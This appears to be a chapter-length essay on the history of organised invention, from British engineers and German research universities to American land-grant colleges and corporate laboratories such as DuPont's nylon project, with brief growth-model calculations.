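Engineers, however, were one group in early industrial Britain whose members increasingly invented for a living. Hanlon (2022) traced the group's growth through biographies, patents and construction projects in *The Rise of the Engineer*, published in *The Economic Journal* in 2025.

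In the mid-eighteenth century, most mechanical inventors were manufacturers who improved the machines of their own trade. Hanlon explains that engineers instead specialized in design. They sold or licensed their patents, or went into partnership with a business owner, as Watt did with Boulton. Engineers at the time saw themselves as intermediaries between natural philosophers and working mechanics. Most prominent engineers had learned through apprenticeships, often as carpenters or joiners, and formal engineering education came later.

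To find out what engineers did, Hanlon compared the verbs in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* entries for all 439 engineers born before 1850 with those in the entries for 349 manufacturers and 1,547 other people in science and technology. The verb most closely associated with engineers was "design", and "patent" and "invent" were also among the top twenty. Entries for manufacturers were more likely to use "sell" and "expand", and entries for the scientific group "publish" and "graduate". Few engineers in the dictionary were born before 1750, but engineers made up more than 20 percent of the people notable for science or technology who were born in the first half of the nineteenth century.

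The patent records show a similar rise. Hanlon matched 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849 with 8,328 inventors and added data for the 1850s and 1860s. Almost no patents before 1760 named an engineer as an inventor. Engineers' share of patents was about 10 percent in 1800–10, 20 percent by the 1840s and just under 30 percent by the 1860s. No other occupation's share grew in the same way.

Engineers also averaged more patents each, 2.07 compared with 1.52 for all inventors, and they worked with partners more often and in a wider range of technologies. Their patents seem to have been better as well. In the 1850s and 1860s, keeping a patent in force after three years cost £50, more than an average worker earned in a year, and owners paid for only 18 percent of patents. That rate was 4.6 percentage points higher for engineers' patents than for those of other inventors, excluding manufacturers,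 whose patents had a lead of only 1.4 points. Engineers were also more likely to show patented inventions at the Great Exhibition of 1851. An index of patent quality based on mentions in contemporary publications shows no clear advantage for engineers, but a broader index that adds modern sources shows one.

Hanlon followed the same people over time to test whether talented inventors just liked to call themselves engineers. Joseph Bramah, for example, appears in the patent records as a cabinet maker in 1778, an engine maker in 1785 and an engineer only in 1795, when he patented his hydraulic press. He then filed eleven more patents, for inventions as different as a beer engine and a machine for numbering banknotes.

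On average, such inventors filed about 0.25 more patents a year once they described themselves as engineers, a large increase relative to an average of 0.32. Part of this increase is automatic, because an inventor could enter the records as an engineer only by filing a patent. When Hanlon left out that first year, the estimated increase fell to 0.07 patents a year. He expects the true effect to lie between the two kinds of estimate. The inventors also worked with partners more often after they began calling themselves engineers.

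Civil engineering became a profession at about the same time. Hanlon studied 338 major British projects and found that about 75 percent of those from 1600 to 1760 had a chief engineer who had never run a major project before, compared with about 35 percent of those from 1760 to 1830. In the earlier period, Parliament even gave Westminster Bridge, the most expensive project of its time, to a beginner, Charles Labelye. John Smeaton ran 18 major projects in the second half of the eighteenth century and trained five engineers who later ran their own. The Society of Civil Engineers was founded in 1771.

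These engineers' work was the closest thing to organized research in the period. They had training, invented for pay and belonged to a profession with its own firms and societies. But they also supervised construction, surveyed land and advised clients, and much of their work applied known methods to a new site. Counting all their work as research would exaggerate how much research Britain did.

### From specialization to faster growth

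To show how such a profession could speed up growth, Hanlon applies Adam Smith's argument about specialization to inventing, using Paul Romer's model of growth. In Romer's basic equation, the number of new ideas each year is δHA, where H is the number of full-time researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ measures how productive researchers are. Each researcher therefore finds δA ideas a year, a number that rises with the stock of existing ideas.

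At first, A is so small that nobody can make a living from research. All new ideas come from workers who happen to notice an improvement while producing something else, so technology advances slowly. But A rises, and eventually full-time inventing starts to pay. For example, if an invention earns £100 and a skilled craftsman earns £50 a year, specializing becomes attractive once an inventor can expect enough more than one invention every two years to cover the cost of training. Specialists then add ideas faster, which makes research more productive and attracts more people to it. The share of researchers in the population rises and later levels off, and the economy settles into faster growth.

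The change happens only if inventors can profit from their ideas and training does not cost too much. The model is therefore compatible with theories that emphasize property rights, and with Mokyr's emphasis on access to knowledge and skilled craftsmen. Newcomen's steam engine and Arkwright's water frame may have added the last knowledge needed to make full-time engineering worthwhile. If so, professional inventors did not start the Industrial Revolution, although they may explain why it continued.

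The data do not establish that engineers caused faster growth. The summary in NBER's *Engineers and the Industrial Revolution in 19th Century Britain* (2022) credits the change in how people invented with making sustained progress possible, but the paper itself proposes it as one mechanism among several. Fouka, in a discussion of *The Rise of the Engineer*, asks whether "engineer" was simply a name for any productive inventor with varied interests, and whether people adopted it after becoming successful. The test on individual careers cannot settle this. A cabinet maker might have called himself an engineer because he had decided to invent full time, which would fit Hanlon's theory, or because his inventions were already selling well.

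The comparison with France has a similar weakness, because the two countries differed in many ways and one comparison cannot isolate the effect of the engineering profession. Engineers in France also filed more patents than other inventors between 1791 and 1843, but their share of all patents did not take off as it did in Britain. Many of these engineers were British. Hanlon suggests that the difference in engineering may help explain why Britain pulled ahead, and that French engineers mostly trained for public works and military service. Fouka notes, however, that total innovation in the two countries was not very different.

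The timing fits the idea that engineers sustained growth better than the idea that they started it. Engineers appeared on only about a tenth of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, when productivity was still growing very slowly. Crafts estimates that productivity growth first peaked in the third quarter of the century, by which time engineers had become the largest group of inventors. But growth could also have increased the number of engineers, since a richer country with more railways and factories would have had more work for them. Fouka suggests looking at how innovation and growth moved together in each industry. If engineers drove growth, productivity should have risen faster in the industries where they became active, and only after they arrived. Textiles would be hard to fit to this pattern, because the great advances in cotton spinning came from people like Arkwright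 when engineers were still rare in the patent records.

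## Research universities and engineering schools, 1810–1940

British engineers around 1800 trained by apprenticeship, which makes a profession grow slowly because each master can take only a few pupils and teach them only what he knows. During the nineteenth century, universities and engineering schools began to train whole classes for research and invention, with a shared curriculum and a final examination. Bruland and Mowery (2004) write in *Innovation Through Time* that by the end of the century formal training had become far more important for would-be inventors, while the ingenuity of artisans had become less important.

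A new school may train people as inventors when they would otherwise have done other work, or it may only attract people who would have invented anyway. Patents in the college town rise in both cases, but the number of inventors in the country rises only if the school trains new ones.

### The German universities

In the eighteenth century, German universities mainly taught theology and law, and their enrollment was falling. Dittmar and Meisenzahl (2022), in *The Research University, Invention, and Industry*, trace the universities' revival to the French Revolution, which increased educated Germans' interest in science, and to Napoleon's invasion. Prussia lost its main university, at Halle, in the peace of 1807 and founded the University of Berlin in 1809–10 to replace it. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the official behind the plan, wanted professors to do research and students to learn by taking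 part in it.

Some universities had started to change before 1810. Jena created an independent chair of chemistry in 1789 and opened a physical-mechanical institute in 1802, where visiting mechanics could work on new instruments. Leipzig set up a chemical laboratory in 1804. Research institutes and seminars spread widely only from the 1820s, and they cost little. In 1834 the University of Berlin spent 3 percent of its budget on the natural sciences, about as much as 28 skilled workers earned in a year.

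### Liebig's laboratory and the research doctorate

Justus Liebig became a professor of chemistry at the small University of Giessen in 1824, at age 21. Few places then offered students regular laboratory work. Liebig had trained in a laboratory in Paris as the private pupil of an established chemist, and at Giessen he turned this kind of training into a course. Beginners identified the substances in prepared samples and then learned to make compounds. Advanced students each worked on a research problem and reported their progress to Liebig.

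The course depended on a small glass apparatus that Liebig introduced in 1831. Chemists measured the carbon in a compound by burning a weighed sample and measuring the carbon dioxide it gave off. Measuring the gas by volume took great skill. Liebig's apparatus had five bulbs of potash solution that absorbed the gas, so the chemist only had to weigh the apparatus before and after. Students could now get reliable results, and a room full of them could analyze many compounds in a year. Liebig published much of the work in a journal he edited.

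Justus von Liebig's students took his method of laboratory teaching elsewhere. August Wilhelm Hofmann became head of the new Royal College of Chemistry in London in 1845. In 1856 his 18-year-old assistant, William Perkin, tried to make the malaria drug quinine and instead found mauve, the first coal-tar dye to succeed commercially.

German universities also changed what a doctorate meant. Earlier doctorates had mostly certified that the holder had mastered existing learning. A research doctorate required a dissertation with an original finding, examined by professors in the field, so the degree was evidence that its holder could do original research. Renaissance patrons had struggled to tell a good mathematician from a fraud, but an employer who knew no chemistry could now at least ask job candidates for a doctorate.

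### What a discipline does

By the 1860s, chemistry was a discipline with its own university posts, degrees, societies and journals. The search for artificial alizarin shows why this mattered. Alizarin is the red dye in madder root, which farmers grew on a large scale. In 1868 Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann, two chemists in Adolf Baeyer's laboratory in Berlin, heated alizarin with zinc dust, a method Baeyer had recently developed. They obtained anthracene, a known ingredient of coal tar, so they knew what to start from. They then made alizarin from anthracene, with the help of August Kekulé's theory of how carbon atoms form rings.

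A discipline divides a large question, such as how to make a natural dye, into smaller ones that different people can work on, such as which elements the dye contains and how its atoms fit together. They can use each other's answers only if they share methods and terms, which they learn through common training. Baeyer, for example, had learned from Kekulé, who had studied under Liebig.

A discipline also certifies competence. A university hiring someone its staff do not know can rely on the candidate's degree and on other specialists' opinions of the candidate's publications. In Hanlon's patent records, by contrast, anyone could call himself an engineer. Finally, members of a discipline run journals, which let chemists in one city continue work begun in another. From 1830, a Leipzig periodical printed summaries of papers from elsewhere, so chemists could follow the field without reading every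 journal.

Specialization can discourage work on practical problems that fall between two disciplines. Researchers earn their degrees and posts by solving problems their own discipline recognizes, so such work may not advance anyone's career.

### Polytechnics, land-grant colleges and graduate schools

Engineers also got their own schools in this period. The École Polytechnique opened in Paris in 1794 and taught mathematics and science to future state engineers. German states opened technical schools in Karlsruhe in 1825, Munich in 1827 and Dresden in 1828, usually in capitals rather than the old university towns. These schools grew into technical universities, and in 1899 Prussia allowed its own technical universities to award doctorates.

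In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states federal land to pay for colleges that taught agriculture and the mechanical arts. *Engineering Growth* (Valencia Caicedo and Maloney, 2020) reports that reformers, rather than farmers or employers, pushed for these land-grant colleges, and that the colleges had trouble finding enough students for decades. But by 1900 the colleges were training 76 percent of the country's mechanical engineers and 63 percent of its civil and electrical engineers.

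Johns Hopkins University, which opened in 1876, was the first American research university and copied the German model, according to an essay on American innovation from BBVA OpenMind. Other universities added graduate schools. US education statistics show 382 doctorates in all subjects in 1900 and 3,290 in 1940, an increase of about 5.5 percent a year. Quality improved more slowly, and until the 1930s nearly all serious American scientists completed their studies in Europe.

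### German towns near a university

Dittmar and Meisenzahl measured the effect of the German universities on industry using an encyclopedia of 2,254 cities and towns that records when factories and workshops opened. They compared towns within about 60 kilometers of a university, the median distance, with towns farther away. They counted 181 manufacturing records in the nearer towns and 186 in the others for 1760 to 1799. For 1800 to 1859, they counted 1,427 in the nearer towns and 988 in the others.

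Most of these universities dated from before 1600, so nobody had chosen their locations because industry was about to grow there. Towns nearer to the universities gained about 0.14 more manufacturing records per 20-year period than the others; the average was 0.27. When Dittmar and Meisenzahl compared only towns in the same territory, which shared the same laws and trade conditions, the estimate fell to 0.07 but remained statistically significant. The difference appeared before Germany had railways and was larger in industries where university-educated people had made at least half of the inventions.

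Companies near universities also seem to have had better technology. In Saxony, they were more likely to use machines. At the Great Exhibition of 1851, 38 percent of exhibits from German towns near a university won an award, compared with 24 percent of those from towns farther away.

Some of this probably came from training. Dittmar, in a summary for the Hoover Institution, reports a dramatic increase in the share of inventors and scientists with a university education, and says that technicians attended university workshops without enrolling for a degree. But a manufacturer who opened a factory near Jena might otherwise have opened it somewhere else, so comparing towns cannot show how much of the new industry Germany would have had anyway. The gap between the towns also began before most of the research institutes existed and before Liebig had trained anyone, so lectures and contact with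 professors may at first have mattered more than research degrees.

In the same data, advanced secondary schools were more common in industrial towns, but they usually opened after manufacturing had increased, so the correlation alone doesn't show that schools caused industrial growth. The technical universities had no statistically significant relationship with manufacturing in their own cities, although their graduates could work elsewhere.

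### American towns that almost got a college

In 1886 a committee choosing a site for Georgia's new technical college voted 23 times without a majority. On the 24th ballot, Atlanta beat Macon by one vote. Andrews (2023), in *How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention?*, used decisions like this to find places that could easily have had a college. There were 63 such runner-up sites, according to a summary in the American Economic Association's *Colleges and local economic growth* (2023). Andrews compared patents in the winning and losing counties between 1836 and 2010.

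Counties that won a college had 62 percent more patents a year as a result. But their population also grew by roughly 65 percent relative to the runners-up, so patents per person hardly changed. Andrews matched patents with college yearbooks and found that only 12 percent of the patents in a college's county came from its own alumni or faculty. Colleges with a technical focus did not raise patenting much more than other colleges did.

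Some of the losing counties received another state institution instead, such as the state capital, an insane asylum or a prison. Patenting rose almost as much there as in the college counties. This suggests that the colleges raised local invention mostly by attracting people, since asylums and prisons did not train inventors.

The study is much less informative about the effect on the country as a whole. An engineer who studied in Atlanta and patented in Pittsburgh is not counted among the 12 percent, and a college can produce many inventors even if few of them stay in its county. College research may also have benefited people far away. Andrews (2021), in *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output*, found that land-grant colleges raised local invention less than other colleges did but led to more new crop varieties, which farmers elsewhere could also plant.

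### Engineers and later income

Valencia Caicedo and Maloney studied engineers' effect on income rather than on patents. They used the 1880 census to calculate engineers' share of the workforce in about 1,900 US counties, and compared it with household income in 2000. Counties whose share was one standard deviation higher in 1880 had incomes about 10 percent higher in 2000. The estimate controls for literacy, railways, manufacturing and the number of lawyers and doctors, among other things.

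Engineers may have moved to places with good prospects, so Valencia Caicedo and Maloney used distance to the nearest land-grant college to predict how many engineers a county had. Counties with more manufacturing in 1850 or 1860 were no more likely to get a college, so differences in engineering due to distance should not reflect earlier industry. This method gave an estimate of about 11 percent.

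The method works only if the colleges affected later income solely through engineers. Andrews's results cast some doubt on this, because colleges also attracted people in general. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney got much the same result when they left out the counties that contained the colleges, which removes the most direct effect of this kind. They also acknowledge that some "engineers" in the 1880 census may have had no advanced technical education. The census shows where people lived rather than where they had trained, so a county may have gained from engineers who moved there.

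Patents accounted for only about 15 percent of the relationship between engineers and income. The rest probably came from engineers helping local companies adopt existing technology. In most of the United States in 1880, an engineering school may have been more useful for spreading that technology than for developing new technology.

The same pattern appears between countries. In 1900 Sweden and Denmark had incomes similar to Argentina's but far more engineers relative to their workforces, and they later grew much richer. The World Bank's *Engineering growth* describes Sweden as too poor then to employ all the people it educated, so it probably did not have many engineers merely because it was rich. In the published version of their study, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2022) estimate that differences in the number of engineers can explain about a quarter of the later divergence in income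 within the Americas. But countries that train many engineers usually have other advantages too, and there are far fewer countries than counties to compare.

### Finnish students and the nearest engineering school

None of these studies follows individual students. The clearest research that does comes from Finland and concerns a later period. In 1945 Finland had two universities that taught engineering, both in the south. Oulu, more than 600 kilometers north of Helsinki, began teaching it in 1959, followed by Tampere in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969. A person who grew up in Oulu and turned 18 in 1958 had to move far away to study engineering at a university, while someone a year younger could study it at home.

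In *Education and Invention*, Toivanen and Väänänen (2011) matched US patents from 1988 to 1996 with Finnish population records and identified 2,328 inventors born between 1932 and 1963. About a third of them were university-trained engineers, compared with 3 percent of a random sample of working-age people. To test whether engineering education made people more likely to invent, they used the distance from each person's birthplace to the nearest engineering university in the year the person turned 18. People with a shorter distance were more likely to get an engineering degree.

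Toivanen and Väänänen estimate that a master's degree in engineering raised a person's chance of patenting by about 15 percentage points. That is 2.5 times what a simple comparison of engineers with other people would suggest, possibly because living far from an engineering school had kept many inventive people out of the field. They calculate that without the three new engineering schools, Finns would have received about 20 percent fewer US patents.

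This is good evidence that engineering schools can make inventors, because it depends on where people were born, not where they later chose to live. But a new university might also attract companies to its region, giving local graduates more opportunities to patent. Toivanen and Väänänen add in *Does education lead to more innovation?* that inventors are not typical engineers, so admitting many more students would not necessarily produce inventors at the same rate.

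The benefits may also extend to the next generation. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues studied 1.45 million Finns and found that having a parent with a master's degree greatly increased a child's chance of becoming an inventor.

### What happened when the professors left

The Nazi government's dismissal of professors unintentionally showed how much good teachers matter. In April 1933 the government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including most university professors with Jewish parents or grandparents. Over two years, German universities lost 18.3 percent of their mathematicians. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half, while others lost nobody.

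In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) compared doctoral students in these departments before and after the dismissals. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. When quality was one standard deviation higher, students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. They also received about 6 more citations over their careers, where the average was 11.

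Good departments normally attract good students, so it is hard to tell how much the teaching adds. In the case Waldinger studied, the teachers changed suddenly for political reasons, and the students' results got worse. His evidence therefore supports the view that universities make researchers, although he measured academic success, not inventions.

In a later paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that department quality had no effect on the output of the professors who remained. Their output depended more on their coauthors, who often worked elsewhere. Universities seem to matter most to researchers who do not yet have such contacts.

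The dismissals also helped American industry. German and Austrian universities had 535 academic chemists. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) used patents to identify the chemists' fields. German academic chemists had patented in 166 technology classes, and the émigrés had patented in 60 of these. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31 percent more in those 60 classes than in the rest.

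Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were already promising, Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis with the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody could have planned for an American career. The estimated increase was even larger, at 71 percent. It may be larger partly because antisemitism kept the émigrés out of some of the best jobs. Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he looked "too Jewish." The estimated effect was considerably smaller when Moser and colleagues allowed for existing trends in each class, so its exact size is uncertain.

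The increase came from Americans who entered these fields after the émigrés arrived, not from greater productivity among inventors already working in them. Most of the entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so many of the people the émigrés attracted to their subjects were apparently new to chemical invention. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, which is consistent with the time it takes to pass on expertise.

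### How fast training can multiply researchers

Even a successful training system can expand only so fast, because new researchers have to learn from existing ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each researcher trains one new researcher every ten years, that training takes six years, and that one researcher in 30 leaves the profession each year, so careers last 30 years on average.

Let N(t) be the number of researchers in year t. The people who finish their training this year started six years ago, when there were N(t − 6) researchers to train them. The yearly change in the number of researchers is therefore

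dN/dt = 0.1 × N(t − 6) − N(t)/30.

If the number grows at a steady rate r, there were exp(−6r) times as many researchers six years ago as there are now. Dividing the equation by N(t) and moving the departures to the left gives

r + 1/30 = 0.1 × exp(−6r).

The solution is r = 0.044, or about 4.4 percent a year, because both sides then equal about 0.077. At that rate the number of researchers doubles in 16 years. This is close to Hanson's 15 years for the industrial economy, but other plausible inputs give very different answers:

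| New researchers per researcher per year | Years of training | Average career in years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 30 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| 0.2 | 6 | 30 | 8.6% | 8 years |
| 0.05 | 6 | 30 | 1.3% | 54 years |
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 | 5.2% | 13 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 3.6% | 19 years |
| 0.1 | 6 | 40 | 4.9% | 14 years |

The growth estimate also depends on the assumption about departures. If everyone worked for exactly 30 years instead of leaving at random, growth would be 5.8 percent, because a growing profession has many young members and few near retirement. If 1.7 percent of engineers left each year, as Valencia Caicedo and Maloney assume, and the other inputs stayed the same, growth would be 5.5 percent.

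The number of new researchers that each researcher trains per year has the largest effect in the table. This number is an average that includes people who train nobody, such as most researchers in companies. If half of all researchers work in companies and train nobody, each professor has to train 0.2 people a year to keep the average at 0.1. Longer training, which may become necessary as knowledge grows, also slows growth, but its effect is smaller.

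Schools can get around the limit for a while by teaching larger classes. Finnish universities raised their yearly intake of engineering students from 600 to 1,800 in less than 20 years, growth of at least 5.6 percent a year. But Waldinger's results suggest that students will do worse if good teachers become scarce. A country can also get training from abroad, as the United States did when it sent students to Europe and later took in European professors.

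## Corporate laboratories and paid research since the 1870s

In the 1870s, few companies were willing to pay trained researchers. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) quotes T. D. Lockwood, head of the patent department at the American Bell Telephone Company, who in 1885 was "fully convinced" that employing professional inventors would never pay. His department spent much of its time examining inventions that outsiders offered for sale, and the company bought a few of them. By 1925, Bell's successor, AT&T, was spending $11.7 million a year on its own research and development.

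### The German dye companies and Menlo Park

The first scientists in industry mostly did routine work. Mowery and Rosenberg, in *The U.S. research system before 1945*, trace American industrial research to factory laboratories that analyzed materials and checked quality. German dye companies likewise hired their first chemists to help run production. According to the company history *1868 / In-house Research*, BASF appointed Heinrich Caro as its first head of research in 1868. A year later he worked with Graebe and Liebermann to adapt their alizarin synthesis to the factory, using sulfuric acid instead of expensive bromine. The dye became BASF's first worldwide success.

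Research became a department when companies freed some chemists from production altogether. In the "Invention" chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton dates Bayer's research laboratory to 1891. Even in the early 1900s, only about a fifth of Bayer's chemists worked in research.

By then the German companies had led the industry for decades. ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008) puts their share of the world synthetic dye market at about 50 percent in 1870 and 85 percent in 1900. Research departments therefore cannot explain how Germany took the lead, although they may have helped extend it. Cheap materials and a large home market cannot explain it either, since Britain and the United States had more of both. The usual explanation, summarized in Cramer's *Patent Law, Research, and Competitiveness*, is that Germany had a good patent law and many trained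 chemists. Companies such as Bayer and BASF put the chemists to work on new processes and patented the results, which lowered their costs and led to new products such as synthetic indigo.

Thomas Edison opened a laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876 to produce inventions rather than to serve a factory. He employed machinists, glassblowers, chemists and a mathematician, who could build and test a device within days of his suggesting it. They produced the phonograph in 1877 and a practical electric lamp in 1879, and then the generators, meters and wiring that a lighting system needed. Telegraph companies and investors paid for the work in return for rights to the patents. But Menlo Park depended on Edison's ideas and reputation, and he left it in the 1880s. A company that wanted research to continue for decades had to make it independent of any one inventor.

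### General Electric and AT&T

General Electric, which had inherited Edison's lamp business, opened a research laboratory in 1900 because it feared losing that business. Edison's main lamp patents had expired in 1894, and European chemists had invented rival lights, including one that needed no vacuum and was 50 percent more efficient.

The glass of GE's lamps gradually turned black. Irving Langmuir, a chemist with a doctorate from Göttingen, found that the cause was tungsten evaporating from the hot filament. Many researchers had blamed water vapor or other gas left in the bulb, which suggested improving the vacuum, but Langmuir found that even a perfect vacuum would hardly lengthen the lamp's life. In 1913 he instead filled the bulb with an inert gas, which slowed the evaporation. His related work on surface chemistry won him a Nobel Prize in 1932.

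AT&T learned that it needed research to make use of an invention it had bought. In 1913 it acquired rights to the audion, a vacuum tube that could detect radio signals. Its inventor, Lee De Forest, did not understand how it worked or realize that it could also amplify signals. The tube was erratic, and its filaments broke easily. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) describes how the physicist H. D. Arnold and a team of 25 spent two years making it reliable. By 1915 the improved tubes were amplifying calls between New York and San Francisco. In 1925 AT&T moved its research into a separate company, Bell Telephone Laboratories, where William Shockley, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain developed the transistor in 1947.

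### Nylon, from question to product

In December 1926 Charles Stine, head of DuPont's chemical department, asked the company to pay for "pure science work" with no product in mind. He argued that it would improve DuPont's reputation, attract good chemists and perhaps lead to something useful. Distillations' *Nylon* reports that he got $25,000 a month and permission to hire 25 chemists. The funding was small, equal to about 5 percent of DuPont's research spending in 1930.

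Stine had trouble hiring because academic chemists doubted that a company would let them choose their own problems. Wallace Carothers, an instructor at Harvard, accepted once DuPont promised him that freedom. The new job also nearly doubled his salary.

Carothers wanted to know what polymers such as rubber, silk and cellulose are. Many chemists believed they consisted of small molecules held together by some unknown force. Others thought each polymer was one very long molecule with ordinary chemical bonds. Carothers decided to build long molecules himself by linking small ones that had a reactive group at each end, like paper clips in a chain.

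In 1928 Wallace Carothers began combining acids with alcohols to make polyesters. The reaction also produced water, which kept the polymer chains short. In April 1930 his colleague Julian Hill removed the water with a new kind of still and got chains about three times as long. Hill touched the hot material with a glass rod and drew out a thread. After it cooled, he could stretch it to several times its length, which lined up the molecules and made the thread strong and elastic.

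Hill had made a synthetic fiber, but it melted in boiling water, which made it unsuitable for clothing. By 1933 the work had stopped. Elmer Bolton, who had replaced Stine and preferred research with a definite use, urged Carothers to try again. In 1934 Carothers's group turned to polyamides, which are made from acids and amines and melt at much higher temperatures. Within a year they had two good candidates. Carothers preferred 5,10, named after the numbers of carbon atoms in its ingredients, but Bolton chose 6,6 because its ingredients were easier to make from benzene, which came from coal tar.

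Most of the work on nylon was still to come. One of its two ingredients was made only in laboratories. DuPont also wanted to spin the fiber directly from melted nylon, which no company had done with any polymer. Nylon starts to decompose just above its melting point, and the resulting gas made bubbles in the thread. Engineers solved this by keeping the melt under 4,000 pounds per square inch of pressure, which required special pumps and a new grade of stainless steel. Thirty scientists worked on the yarn's coating alone, after earlier coatings had corroded knitting needles and gummed up the machines.

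The American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon* reports that more than 230 chemists and engineers worked on the project before construction of the factory began in 1938, at a cost of $27 million. The $27 million probably covers more than research, because DuPont's entire research budget in 1935 was $6.6 million. Carothers, who died in 1937, had arrived at DuPont almost 12 years before the factory opened in December 1939. Nylon sales reached $25 million in 1941.

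Carothers could not have planned nylon in 1928, and DuPont might have stopped at an interesting thread without Bolton. The later stages of development fit Whitehead's description of a disciplined attack on one difficulty after another, and required far more people than the original discovery.

### Laboratories and staff between the wars

The National Research Council, set up during the First World War to mobilize American scientists, campaigned for industrial research after the war with magazine articles, radio talks and laboratory tours for executives. Hintz's *Selling the Research Idea* reports that the number of American industrial laboratories rose from 297 in 1920 to 2,264 in 1940. These figures come from the council's own surveys, and some of the increase may be due to better coverage.

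Staff numbers grew even faster, from 2,775 scientists and engineers in manufacturers' laboratories in 1921 to 45,941 in 1946, or about 12 percent a year. The number of new American doctorates grew less than half as fast, so the laboratories must have hired many people without doctorates or recruited from other jobs. A National Academies directory lists 54,321 scientific staff in 1945–46, of whom about three quarters were chemists or engineers and only one in 20 was a physicist.

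A few companies employed most corporate research staff. Worley (1962), in *The Changing Direction of Research and Development Employment Among Firms*, counted 10,487 research staff at the 100 largest employers of such staff in 1927 and 30,083 in 1938. The top ten employed 64 percent of them in 1927 and 47 percent in 1938. But these companies were also large overall, and Mowery, in *Industrial Research and Firm Size, Survival, and Growth in American Manufacturing, 1921–1946*, found that large firms did no more research relative to their size than small ones.

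American manufacturers' laboratories employed fewer than 3,000 scientists and engineers in 1921, so they can hardly have sustained the country's growth before then. If they mattered to the whole economy, their effect should appear from the 1920s onward.

### Why a company pays for knowledge

Research findings can leak to competitors, so a company needs reason to expect that it will keep enough of the benefit. Large sales are one such reason. If research makes every lamp worth one cent more, a company that sells 100 million lamps a year gains $1 million, while one that sells 10 million gains $100,000. In 1900 GE had nearly 90 percent of the American lamp market. Its rival Westinghouse later had 13 percent, and a 1911 antitrust settlement entitled Westinghouse to GE's lamp patents and technical information, so it had little reason to do its own lamp research.

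The law also encouraged research. According to BBVA OpenMind, American courts strengthened patent holders' rights between 1890 and 1910, while antitrust law made it harder for companies to grow by buying competitors. Large companies turned to new products instead, and DuPont used research to move beyond explosives.

Companies also needed researchers to be able to use knowledge from outside. In the 1910s DuPont repeatedly failed to start making rayon from British patents because its staff did not know enough to use them, and in 1920 it went into business with a French rayon company. This fits Kealey and Ricketts's view of research as a contribution good. Corporate laboratories also looked for inventions to buy, and many of DuPont's major products in this period began outside the company.

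Arora and colleagues put some of these motives into a model. A company chooses an amount of innovation, d, and an amount of research, r. Each unit of innovation costs φ(r, u), where u is the stock of relevant university science, and the cost falls when either r or u rises. Research itself costs γr²/2. Leaving aside how competitors react, the company should expand its research until a little more of it saves exactly as much as it costs:

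−d × ∂φ/∂r = γr.

The saving on the left is proportional to d, so companies that innovate a lot have more reason to do research. University science might make a company's own researchers more productive, so that the company hires more of them, or it might give the company what it needs without hiring any.

### Laboratories in place of universities

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) conclude that American companies in the 1920s and 1930s did research because universities could not supply the science they needed. In electrical engineering, for example, no leading American university awarded more than two doctorates a year until the 1930s. AT&T spent $23.2 million on research and development in 1930, about nine times the research spending of the University of Chicago, the biggest academic spender.

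The data in the 2022 version cover 466 companies with patents in fields related to science, from 1926 to 1940. About two thirds had a laboratory, and 43 percent published at least one scientific paper. Arora and colleagues measured how far American universities lagged in the sciences a company relied on by calculating Europeans' share of the papers published in those sciences between 1900 and 1920. Where the gap was one standard deviation larger, the company's own scientists published about twice as many papers. The relationship came almost entirely from companies whose patents cited scientific papers, and it was stronger for companies with large market shares and little competition.

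The research also seems to have been valuable to the companies. Those that had published one standard deviation more research had about 12 percent more patents in the top 5 percent by stock-market value, and a 9 percent higher ratio of market value to book value. But the number of laboratory employees had no clear relationship with valuable patents, perhaps because many laboratories did testing and development rather than science.

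These are correlations, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, and good management might explain why a company had both good scientists and valuable patents. One of the main measures also rests on little data, since the companies' 92,330 patents contained only 237 citations to scientific papers. The link with weak universities is harder to explain by good management alone. American companies did some of the basic science in electronics and polymers themselves, so they were not only applying what universities had discovered.

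### Was invention now routine?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had once credited progress to bold entrepreneurs, wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that "innovation itself is being reduced to routine". He thought teams of trained specialists could now predictably produce what a company required. He also thought large companies with some monopoly power did more for progress than small competitors did.

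John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman challenged this view in *The Sources of Invention* (1958), with histories of about 60 major twentieth-century inventions. They credited more than half to individuals who worked independently or in places, such as universities, that let them choose their own problems. Nylon and the transistor came from corporate laboratories, but the jet engine and the photocopier did not. Chester Carlson, who worked in a company's patent department, invented the dry copying process in his own time in 1938.

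Carlson's case also shows why the count is hard to interpret. A research institute and a small company, later called Xerox, spent more than a decade turning his process into a successful office copier, which went on sale in 1959. Independent inventors may have had many of the best ideas while organized teams did most of the work of developing them.

In 1900 most patents still went to individuals, many of them professional inventors. People who obtained ten or more patents in their lifetimes accounted for 5 percent of American patents in 1870 and 25 percent in 1911, and they often sold their rights to companies. Edgerton points out that the inventions that frightened large companies into research came from outside industrial laboratories. GE feared a German professor's lamp, AT&T the radio of inventors such as Guglielmo Marconi, and Kodak the Lumière brothers' color photographs. In Edgerton's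 view, corporate laboratories did not reach their full importance until after 1945. Ford's Model T did not come out of a laboratory, and users and shop-floor workers made many improvements that no list of great inventions includes.

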